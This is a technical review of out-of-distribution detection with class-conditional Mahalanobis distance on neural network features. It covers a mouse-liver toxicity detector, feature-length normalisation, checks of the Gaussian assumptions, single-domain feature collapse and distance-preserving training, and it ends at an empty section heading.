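Before a drug reaches human trials, pathologists examine animal tissue for signs of harm. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built to help with this, using 742 microscope slides of mouse liver from 44 studies. A pathologist had marked regions of healthy tissue and of common kinds of damage. The test slides came from studies not used for training.

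They fine-tuned DINOv2 to classify every pixel as healthy or as a known type of damage, and used the distance to the clusters to flag anything else. To test this, they left two categories out of the training data. Apoptosis, the death of single cells, was the near case because it resembles some known types of damage. Artifacts such as folds and stains were the far case.

Graf and colleagues modify the basic score by scaling the vectors to length 1 and measuring the distance only to the class that the classifier predicts. Using only the predicted class allows a separate threshold for each class, which they needed because some types of damage vary far more than healthy tissue. With a single threshold, the detector rejected 28.1% of the pixels with known damage as unknown. Separate thresholds reduced this to 3.6%, but raised the share of unknown pixels classified as known damage from 0.7% to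 10.5%. They preferred separate thresholds because known damage is probably more common in practice.

With separate thresholds, the main results, averaged over five trained networks, were:

| Error | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage or artifacts labelled healthy (average over classes) | 3.32% | 0.16% |
| Healthy tissue flagged | 0.33% | 0.35% |
| Unknown categories labelled healthy | 30.05% | 0.11% |

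The distance was therefore far better at the task that matters most for safety, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of these came from the classifier, which labelled 0.25% of healthy pixels as known damage, and the distance added another 0.09 percentage points.

The distances also show why the Gaussian formula would have failed. For the network's 768 features, the formula puts the 95% threshold for squared distance at 834. On the test slides, the average squared distance was about 1,000 for the known classes, 4,387 for apoptosis and 7,246 for artifacts. This threshold would have been below the average for known tissue, even though the unknown categories were easy to tell apart from known tissue.

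Graf and colleagues then applied the detector to a study in which mice had received increasing doses of a drug candidate. A pathologist had already found that small cavities in the liver cells became more common as the dose rose. The detector measured the same increase, and neither the pathologist nor the detector found such a trend for other types of damage. The detector also flagged some healthy tissue with little glycogen, a stored sugar, because most of the healthy training tissue was rich in it. This difference in glycogen is a covariate shift, and flagging it is a false alarm for a pathologist looking for damage.

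The evidence on unknown categories is thin, with only 78 marked regions in two categories, while the known classes had 1,101 regions each on average. Graf and colleagues also did not measure whether the detector saves pathologists time. In six slides from untreated animals, most false alarms were at the edge of the tissue or smaller than a cell nucleus, and they expect a simple filter to remove many of these. The most accurate version takes 83 minutes per slide because it averages over 36 shifted copies of each image tile. A single pass takes 3.2 minutes, but it labelled 0.65% of damage and artifacts as healthy with a single threshold for all classes, compared with 0.20% for the averaged version.

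## Checking the Gaussian assumption and normalising the features

Setting the threshold on held-out images controls the false-alarm rate but doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, which depends on how well the means and the tied covariance describe the classes. Müller and Hein looked into this because the Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others that classify better. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, has an accuracy of 87.1% on ImageNet but an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. A ViT-B/16 trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation, is less accurate, at 84.5%, but has a lower FPR95 of 31.3%.

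They suspected that SwinV2-B's features violate the distance's assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. The three checks below test this using only the training features.

### Comparing vector lengths with simulated ones

If a class is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of its feature vectors has the following mean and variance:

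$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma+\|\mu\|^2\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2=\sum_j\big(2\lambda_j^2+4\mu_j^2\lambda_j\big)$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th eigenvector and $\mu_j$ is the component of the mean along it. To derive this, we rotate the coordinate axes onto the eigenvectors. The rotation leaves every length unchanged and makes the coordinates independent, so the variances of the squared coordinates add.

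With many features, the random variations in their values largely cancel. If there are 1,024 features, each with mean 1 and variance 1, the squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so about 95% of the vectors have a length between 43.5 and 47. With the two features of the toy cats, the squared length would average 5.25 with a standard deviation of 4.3.

The cancellation is weaker if a few directions hold most of the variance, so there is no fixed number that every network should match. We therefore draw random vectors from the Gaussian fitted to each class and compare their lengths with those of the real feature vectors. A network passes this check if the two sets of lengths have similar averages and spreads.

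SwinV2-B fails the check because its feature lengths vary much more than the simulated ones, both within classes and between them, and have heavy tails (far too many extreme values). The excess variation between classes has a different cause from the excess within them. The average squared length of a class equals $\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma_c+\|\hat\mu_c\|^2$ whatever the shape of its distribution, so if this average differs from the simulated one, the total variance of the class differs from that of the tied covariance. Heavy tails within a single class suggest that the class isn't Gaussian.

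The augreg ViT roughly passes, but three other networks with the same ViT-B/16 architecture fail. One of them started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg ViT and differs only in the learning rate and image alterations used in its final training on ImageNet. Its accuracy is slightly higher, at 85.1%, but its FPR95 on NINCO is 69.8%.

### Quantile plots

A quantile plot checks the shape of the clusters along one direction:

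1. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its class.
2. Project the deviations onto the chosen direction and divide them by their standard deviation.
3. Sort the results and plot them against the values that a standard bell curve would give at the same ranks.

In a quantile-quantile plot, Gaussian features give a straight diagonal line, and heavy tails make the ends bend away from it. For example, one value in a thousand from a standard Gaussian should exceed 3.09, so if the data reach 4 at that rank, the right end of the plot lies well above the diagonal. Müller and Hein plotted three directions for each of several networks. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, had heavy tails, while the augreg ViT stayed close to the line.

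A bent line doesn't show which assumption has failed, because the plot pools all classes. If every class were Gaussian but half of them had a variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, almost three values in a thousand would exceed 3.09 instead of one. Plotting a few large classes separately would show which assumption has failed.

A straight line on a Q-Q plot of the features along a random direction does not establish that a class is Gaussian. A random direction mixes hundreds of features, and such mixtures often look Gaussian even when the separate features do not. A class with hidden subclasses may look Gaussian in every direction except the one that separates them. It therefore makes sense to also test eigenvectors with large and small variances and, for a suspicious class, the direction in which it varies most.

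### Class covariances against the tied one

To compare the covariance of class $c$ with the tied covariance, we whiten the space, so that the tied variance is 1 in every direction. The matrix

$$A_c=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\hat\Sigma_c-\hat\Sigma\big)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

then contains the excess or shortfall of the class. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the variance of the class differs from the tied variance by $u^\top A_cu$. Müller and Hein square this difference and average it over all directions, which gives

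$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_cu)^2\big]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+(\mathrm{tr}\,A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. They then average over the classes. A score of 0 means that all classes have the same covariance. If every class had either 50% more or 50% less variance than the tied covariance in all directions, the score would be 0.25.

In the toy example, the variances along the first feature are 1.5 for cats, 0.5 for dogs and 1 for trucks. $A_c$ is diag(0.5, 0) for cats and diag(−0.5, 0) for dogs. Cats and dogs each score $(0.5+0.25)/8=0.094$ and trucks score 0, so the average over the three classes is 0.06.

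SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the augreg ViT 0.05. The square roots of these scores show that, in a typical direction, the variance of a class differs from the tied variance by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg ViT.

Even the augreg ViT would fail a strict test. If all classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, estimating each covariance from 1,300 images would give a score of only about $2/1300=0.0015$. With more than a million vectors, almost any real network will deviate detectably from this Gaussian model, so the size of the deviation is more useful than its statistical significance.

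### Why short vectors look normal

In SwinV2-B, the length of a feature vector largely determined its distance to the clusters. Pictures with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they showed an ImageNet class, which is why the detector missed many NINCO pictures.

To test this directly, Müller and Hein multiplied the NINCO vectors by a factor $\alpha$ and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. Doubling the lengths reduced the false acceptances to zero. Halving them made the detector accept every NINCO picture, and it still did so at $\alpha=0$, where every NINCO vector was zero.

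This seems odd if we imagine tight clusters around distant means, but the toy example has the same problem. The origin is at a squared distance of 4 from the cat mean, below the threshold of 5.99. With many features the effect is stronger, because most of an ordinary picture's distance comes from small deviations in hundreds of directions, and shrinking the vector shrinks them all. If we multiply the vectors of a class by $\alpha$, their average squared distance to the original class mean becomes

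$$(1-\alpha)^2M+\alpha^2d,\qquad M=\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

With 1,024 features and $M=800$, this is 1,024 at the original length, 456 at half the length, 800 at zero and 4,896 at double the length. A picture whose feature vector is half the usual length would look far more typical of the class than the real members do.

This also explains why cluster distance often failed to detect the 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, that Bitterwolf and colleagues had used to test detectors. Images with so little variation tend to activate the network weakly, which produces short vectors.

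Vector length alone would not reliably detect off-distribution inputs either. The synthetic images usually had short vectors, but in many networks the NINCO vectors tended to be longer than those of ImageNet pictures.

### Dividing by the length

The remedy, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length, $\hat z=z/\|z\|$, before computing the class means and the tied covariance, and to normalise each new input's vector in the same way. Normalised vectors lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. But Gaussian vectors with many features have nearly equal lengths, so normalised vectors can be closer to Gaussian than the originals when the original lengths vary widely.

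For SwinV2-B, normalisation reduced the covariance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The quantile plots also moved closer to the diagonal. Before normalisation, the 5% of ImageNet test pictures that the detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and afterwards from 728. Müller and Hein compare this with an ideal of 1,000, but with 50 test pictures per class, random rejections would come from only about 920 classes.

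The mismatch fell in ten of the eleven networks for which they report it. The table shows six of them, with FPR95 averaged over five off-distribution test sets:

| Network | Mismatch, original | Mismatch, normalised | FPR95, original | FPR95, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
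| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

The table is stronger evidence that normalisation helps than it is for the explanation of why. If a poor covariance fit were the main cause of poor detection, ConvNeXtV2-B should do much worse than the miil network, whose mismatch score is half as large. It does much better, both before and after normalisation. The mismatch score is therefore useful for checking whether the Gaussian model's assumptions may not hold, but it is a bad way to choose between networks.

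Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation reduced the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. One of them, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, and without it the average reduction would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6. On CIFAR-100, the average for eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

The covariance still matters after normalisation. The nearest-neighbour score also uses vectors of length 1, but its average over the 44 networks was 48.9%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude from the improvement that the distance had failed at ImageNet scale because of the geometry of the raw features, not because its principle was wrong.

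### Networks that normalisation does not help

Average FPR95 rose for three of the 44 networks:

| Network | Original | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The two augreg transformers fit the explanation, since the lengths of their feature vectors already varied little and there was nothing for normalisation to correct. Their results got worse, which suggests that the lengths contained some useful information. The evidence is clearer for the ResNet-50, where normalisation lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near test sets but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far ones.

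On the synthetic images, Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 tests before normalisation and none afterwards, and the CLIP transformer went from 14 failures to none. Across all 39 networks, normalisation raised the number without any failures from 4 to 19, but a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet still failed 15 tests, down from 16, and a similar DeiT3-B went from 14 to 15. Synthetic images are easy to make, so anyone who builds a detector can run these tests.

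### Accuracy is a poor guide to detection

Several earlier studies found that more accurate networks are also better at detecting off-distribution inputs, but most of them compared different architectures and relied on softmax confidence or a few similar scores. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of softmax confidence rises almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy among weak and middling networks, but varies much more from about 75% accuracy upwards.

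Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors*) removed the effect of architecture by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. They ran 21 detectors on eight off-distribution test sets. AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, AUROC fell very slightly as accuracy increased (−0.08). Over the whole range, the correlation was 0.04.

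Even the rise may not be due to accuracy, because most of the networks below 76.2% had undergone adversarial training. This training uses pictures altered to mislead the network, and it also changes the scores in other ways. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline above the baseline to strong regularisation, such as blending two training pictures into one. Such regularisation raises accuracy but compresses the features, so known and unknown inputs overlap more. Detectors based on the geometry of the features were less affected than those based on class scores.

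The link is just as weak for Mahalanobis distance. Three of the transformers that Janiak and colleagues tested had accuracies between 83.5% and 83.6%, but their FPR95 values, averaged over five test sets, were 25.3%, 43.3% and 43.5%.

### Local dimension and the spectrum

Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the training features that would predict detection performance better. They first measured how much each eigenvector of the tied covariance contributes to detection. Some networks reached their best FPR95 with only a few high-variance directions, while others required nearly all directions. In one ViT, the low-variance directions contributed most. This variation between networks may explain why Kamoi and Kobayashi found the useful differences in the minor directions, while Ren and colleagues found them in the major ones.

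The best predictor combined two quantities. The first is the local dimension $m$, which measures how many directions the features explore in a small neighbourhood. On a flat sheet, for example, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours, so $m$ is 2. If $r_j$ is the distance from a vector to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that vector is

$$m=-\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big]^{-1}$$

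with $k=50$, averaged over the dataset. The other quantity is the slope $s$ of the within-class spectrum. To find it, we sort the eigenvalues of the tied covariance from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. If each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before, $s$ is −0.01. Across networks, a lower product $m|s|$ went with a lower FPR95, for the plain distance and for two variants, including the relative distance.

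They explain this as a trade-off in which a network with a low local dimension needs very compact clusters, meaning a steep spectrum, while one with a high local dimension can have a flatter spectrum. This is hard to reconcile with the result, because a low dimension together with a flat spectrum gives the lowest product. A simpler explanation is that flat spectra help because they contain fewer of the tiny eigenvalues that magnify noise.

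The analysis of score stability in the same paper fits this simpler reason. It writes the squared distance as the ordinary squared deviation from the mean, called the size, times a stretch factor that depends on direction:

$$D^2=\|\delta\|^2\,W,\qquad W=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\delta$ is the deviation and $p_i$ is the share of its squared length along eigenvector $i$. The toy pictures at (4, 0) and (2, 2) both have a size of 4 relative to the cat mean. Their stretch factors are 1 and 4, which gives the squared distances of 4 and 16. A steep spectrum makes $W$ vary more between pictures of known classes, and this can blur the boundary with unknown ones. In the experiments, flattening the differences in how pictures distribute their deviations over the eigenvectors removed the variation in $W$, as the formula requires.

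### Adjustable normalisation

Dividing by the length removes all differences in length. Janiak and colleagues make this adjustable with an exponent $\beta$:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

Dividing a feature vector $z$ by $\|z\|^\beta$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. At $\beta=0$ nothing changes, and at $\beta=1$ every vector has length 1. If one vector is four times as long as another, it becomes twice as long at $\beta=0.5$, sixteen times as long at $\beta=-1$, and a quarter as long at $\beta=2$. We recompute the means and the covariance after the change, so only these ratios matter, not the overall scale.

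The best value, found by testing each $\beta$ on off-distribution pictures, varied widely between networks and between test sets, and was sometimes negative. Since a user may not have such pictures, Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from the training classes alone:

1. Apply $\phi_\beta$ to held-out ImageNet training pictures for a range of values between −2 and 2.
2. Compute $m|s|$ for each value.
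3. Average the results at the two ends of the range.
4. Choose the value of $\beta$ between the ends whose $m|s|$ is furthest from that average.

If $m|s|$ is 4 at one end of the $\beta$ range, 6 at the other and peaks at 9 for $\beta=0.75$, the rule gives $\beta=0.75$. If the curve dips in the middle instead, the rule gives the $\beta$ at the bottom of the dip. If the curve is nearly monotone, the rule gives the $\beta$ with the largest $m|s|$.

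The rule usually picks the exponent with the highest $m|s|$, because the curve within a network usually has a peak, even though across networks a lower $m|s|$ means better detection. The paper correctly notes that a pattern across networks need not hold within one, but this leaves the rule supported mainly by its results. A fitted formula based on $m$, $s$ and the curvature of the spectrum tracked the stability of the scores only moderately well, with a median rank correlation of 0.54.

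The results, again as average FPR95 over five test sets, were:

| Networks | Original ($\beta=0$) | Normalised ($\beta=1$) | Chosen $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 12 in the main comparison | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Average of all 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| EVA02-B, pretrained only | 53.4% | 44.6% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| EVA02-L, fine-tuned | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

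Over all 21 networks, choosing $\beta$ improved on ordinary normalisation by only 0.4 points. It did better than both fixed settings in ten networks, matched the better one in four and did worse than it in seven. For EVA02-L, choosing $\beta$ was the worst of the three options.

The augreg ViT is the same published network that Müller and Hein tested, so its row is an independent check. In both studies, normalisation raised its FPR95 by about three points, and the results for the larger augreg ViT also agree. But the FPR95 before normalisation was 25.7% in one study and 35.7% in the other, which is a good reason to compare settings only within a study.

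### When to normalise

Dividing each feature vector by its length is a sensible default for a network that someone else has trained. In the tests on 44 networks, FPR95 fell by about 8 points on average in the 41 that improved and rose by less than 3 points in each of the three that got worse. Graf and colleagues normalised the features for their tissue detector because vector lengths can vary strongly in transformers. If the lengths already match the simulated ones, as in the augreg ViT, keeping the original vectors is probably better. Tuning $\beta$ is worth trying when ordinary normalisation performs poorly, but its average gain is too small to justify skipping a test on realistic off-distribution pictures.

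The checks can't identify the best exponent for detection, because they measure only how well the model fits the known classes, and detection also depends on where unknown inputs fall in the feature space. Moderate positive values of $\beta$ often make the features more Gaussian, but Janiak and colleagues found networks where larger or negative values separated unknown inputs better. The experiment in which Li and colleagues deliberately spoiled the covariance also suggests that a better fit doesn't always mean better detection. Suppose an unfamiliar picture is at (8, 0) in the toy example. Its squared distance to the cat mean is 36, so the original detector flags it. Normalisation moves it to (1, 0), the same point as a picture at the cat mean. A user who expects such inputs can normalise and also flag any vector whose original length falls outside the range seen in held-out pictures, though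 this adds some false alarms.

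## Inputs that the clusters cannot expose

Suppose the toy network, whose only classes are cat, dog and truck, receives a picture of an airplane and maps it to (2, 0.1). The squared distance to the cat mean is $0.1^2/0.25=0.04$, far below the threshold of 5.99, so the detector accepts the airplane. A threshold below 0.04 would reject the airplane, but it would also reject 98% of cats.

The airplane image can end up there because training favors features that tell the network's classes apart. The toy network needed two such features, and neither involved wings. If the network discarded everything about wings, no score computed from its features can recover that information.

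The total variation distance makes this exact. Let $t$ be the distance between the features of known pictures and those of unfamiliar ones. At any threshold, the share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector rejects exceeds the share of known pictures it rejects by at most $t$, so its AUROC is at most

$$1-\tfrac12(1-t)^2$$

This limit is 0.5 if the features have the same distribution and 0.875 if $t$ is 0.5. It applies to every score that uses only these features, including nearest neighbours.

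### Unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues build a general case against such detectors from this mechanism. Their argument has four steps:

1. A detector added to a finished classifier has access only to the features and class scores.
2. Training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other, but not features that separate them from everything else.
3. A large cluster distance therefore means that the features are unusual, and low softmax confidence means that the choice between known labels is unclear. Neither means that the input comes from another distribution.
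4. An unfamiliar input can have ordinary features, and an odd picture of a known class can have unusual ones, so some errors will remain whichever score we choose.

The argument shows that detection isn't guaranteed, but we can't infer from it how often detection fails, because a network may keep features that training did not reward it for keeping.

Li and colleagues add that a more accurate model of the known classes would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio of the density of unfamiliar inputs to the density of known ones, and the clusters provide only the density of known inputs.

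They illustrate this with a single feature that follows a standard bell curve for known inputs and the same curve centred on 2 for unfamiliar ones. A Gaussian with mean 0 fits the known inputs perfectly, and distance to its mean gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the mean very far to the left ruins the fit, but the distance then ranks inputs from left to right, which raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value.

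The trick requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs are. If they were centred on −2, the misplaced mean would give an AUROC of 0.079, while the accurate one would still give 0.855. The example shows that the best fit need not be the best detector, but it is also a reason to keep the accurate fit when we don't know where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

### Missing information and irrelevant directions

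To show that features can overlap in practice, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. They then gave it dogs, which landed almost exactly where the cats did, and Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537. The network probably relied on features such as fur to tell cats from vehicles, and dogs share those features. (Unseen dog breeds went undetected in the same way when a network had learned "dog" as one class.)

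An AUROC near 0.5 for one score doesn't prove that the features lack the necessary information, since another score might do better. Li and colleagues therefore estimated a ceiling on detection performance for four ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier on the features of known and unfamiliar pictures, using labels that no real detector would have, and tested it on new pictures of both kinds. It still made errors on the harder test sets, and they call these errors irreducible.

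That term is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier is not the best possible one. If the unfamiliar vectors formed a ring around the cat vectors, a linear classifier would do little better than chance, while distance to the cat mean would detect them easily. The difference may be small in practice. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, compared linear classifiers with small neural networks for the same purpose, and their AUROCs differed by 0.023 on average.

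The other source of error is irrelevant directions, which hide the useful ones. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of the known and unfamiliar features together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers, nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier.

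The choice of directions did not carry over to other test sets. For a ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD (pictures from classes outside ImageNet) made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance, designed to remove irrelevant variation, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) independently found a similar gap in 19 settings with seven datasets. He switched off parts of each network's attention mechanism and recorded how its features changed. A linear classifier trained with labels could separate known from unfamiliar inputs using these changes, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector without such labels consistently came close. The information was present in these settings, but the detectors could not reliably find it.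 In the materials benchmark, the choice of detector was the main limit in only two of the five tasks, and the network's representation was the limit in the other three.

### A worse fit that detected better

In their strangest result, Li and colleagues found that the more they degraded the fitted covariance, the better their ResNet-50 detected the images in ImageNet-OOD. In the last step, they replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance.

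The toy example suggests why. Replacing the covariance diag(1, 0.25) with the identity lowers the squared distance of the picture at (2, 2) from 16 to 4, while the picture at (4, 0) stays at 4. Deviations in low-variance directions therefore count for less. The replacement helps if unfamiliar inputs differ mostly along high-variance directions, as Ren and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 pictures given to a network trained on CIFAR-100, but hurts if the useful differences are in low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for house numbers. Balachandran offers a similar explanation.

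Müller and Hein's normalisation made features more Gaussian and improved detection in 41 of 44 networks. The experiment seems to contradict this, but normalisation changes the features, while Li and colleagues changed only the covariance. Li and colleagues' result also comes from one network and one near test set. It is a good reason not to choose a covariance by its fit alone, but it doesn't show that a poor fit is generally better.

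### Networks trained on one kind of image

Detectors can miss inputs that don't resemble any known class. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors on networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits.

They attribute this to training on a single domain, where all classes share the same visual setting. Every picture in a collection of X-rays is an X-ray, so features that identify X-rays reveal nothing about the diagnosis. Their theorem concerns a network that minimises

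$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y)$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ the feature vector, $y$ the label, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Storing a feature that is independent of the label increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The best representation therefore omits it.

Yang and colleagues call the loss inevitable, but the proof doesn't establish that, because ordinary training doesn't minimise this expression exactly. The expression also covers only the training images, so it does not determine where the network will map a handwritten digit.

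In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost by training networks on eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and food. In six of them, the effective number of directions in which the features varied was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. Faint information still remained outside the main directions, where unfamiliar images had larger components than known images in 28 of 30 comparisons on these six datasets.

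Whether Mahalanobis distance can detect such a faint signal depends on how we regularise the covariance. Suppose the toy network has a third feature with a variance of only 0.0001 within each class, and the airplane deviates by 0.05 in that feature. This adds $0.0025/0.0001=25$ to the squared distance, enough to reject the airplane. If we add 0.1 to every variance to stabilise the inverse, the contribution falls to 0.025 and the detector accepts the airplane again.

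### Pretraining on more varied images

A network pretrained on many kinds of images has features that a single-domain classifier lacks. Yang and colleagues compared a frozen DINOv2 with a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on the single-domain data. The average FPR95 was:

| Network | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.9% | 79.7% |
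| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 38.9% | 61.8% |

The frozen network easily separates a digit from a tissue slide, but it has not learned the differences between types of tissue. Fine-tuning adds that knowledge but weakens the general features, even though the ResNet-50 also started from pretrained weights.

Yang and colleagues therefore use both kinds of features. A filter first rejects any image whose distance to its 50th-nearest training image in the frozen DINOv2's feature space exceeds a threshold, set so that 99% of the training images pass. An ordinary detector then checks the remaining images in the classifier's feature space. The filter helps with images from other domains, but images of new classes within the domain pass it and remain as difficult to detect as before.

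The 2026 paper builds a similar idea into training. Its method removes from DINOv2's features the directions that distinguish the classes, then trains the classifier to reproduce the remainder through an extra output that can be dropped after training. For a ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 on other domains by 11.6 percentage points with Mahalanobis distance and by 12.9 with nearest neighbours, while classification accuracy stayed about the same.

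Larger models also help, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, the largest of which was ViT-G/14, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data. Even for this model, the linear classifier trained with labels had an AUROC below 95%, and the best real detector did worse. The FPR95 of softmax confidence was 77% for a ResNet-50 and 56% for ViT-G/14.

Some results for pretrained networks also look better than they should. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain several of the best networks that Li and colleagues tested. These networks had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes, and their AUROC rose sharply while their ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. This is a real advantage for a user whose unfamiliar inputs also appear in the pretraining data, but the results are weak evidence of how well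 the networks detect objects absent from all their training data.

A more direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but often not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The method works if the extra class's examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives.

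### Training that preserves distances

Instead of adding examples, we can try to stop the network from merging different inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, encourage the network $f$ to satisfy

$$K_L\,\|x_1-x_2\|\;\le\;\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\;\le\;K_U\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for any two inputs. The lower limit keeps different pictures apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in a picture from causing large jumps in the features.

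Residual networks suit this purpose because each block adds a change $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c<1$, then by the triangle inequality the block scales any distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix according to its largest stretch factor, helps keep $c$ small.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten blocks preserve at least $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of the original distance. The lower limit also can't hold for all possible pictures if the network turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, because any continuous function from a space to one of fewer dimensions must merge some points.

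Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class and used the total density as the score. They also tested what each ingredient contributes. The AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Spectral normalisation | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet | no | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Wide ResNet | yes | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
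| VGG-16 | no | 89.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| VGG-16 | yes | 89.6% | 86.4% | 86.6% |

Spectral normalisation made little difference here. The wide ResNet did much better than VGG-16, which has no residual connections, and Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that these connections matter more than the normalisation. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reached the same conclusion. The comparison with VGG-16 is only suggestive, though, because the two networks also differ in size and accuracy. In one case, spectral normalisation did help: it raised the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 78.1% to 83.1% for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

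The method did not solve harder problems. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its AUROC was 59.4% on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of pictures from classes the network was not trained on. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes, scored 50.7%.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that enforcing the distance condition more strongly did not reliably improve the results. They suspect this is because distance is measured between pixel values. Shifting a picture of a striped cat by a few pixels can change those values a lot without changing what the picture shows, while pictures of two different animals against the same background may have similar values.

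Another objection, made in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024), is that a small upper limit $K_U$ packs the features more tightly around their mean and so makes merging worse. This carries little weight for Mahalanobis distance, because dividing every feature by 10 also divides $K_U$ by 10 but doesn't change any Mahalanobis distance once we refit the covariance.

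In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) use an earlier layer of an already trained network, where the classes have not yet collapsed. They choose the layer with the best nearest-mean accuracy among those where the within-class variance exceeds 20% of the total. In the toy example this share is $1.25/9.47$, or 13%, so they would move to an earlier layer. They report that their method matches or exceeds methods that require retraining, and that it also works with VGG-16.

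### Changed images of known classes

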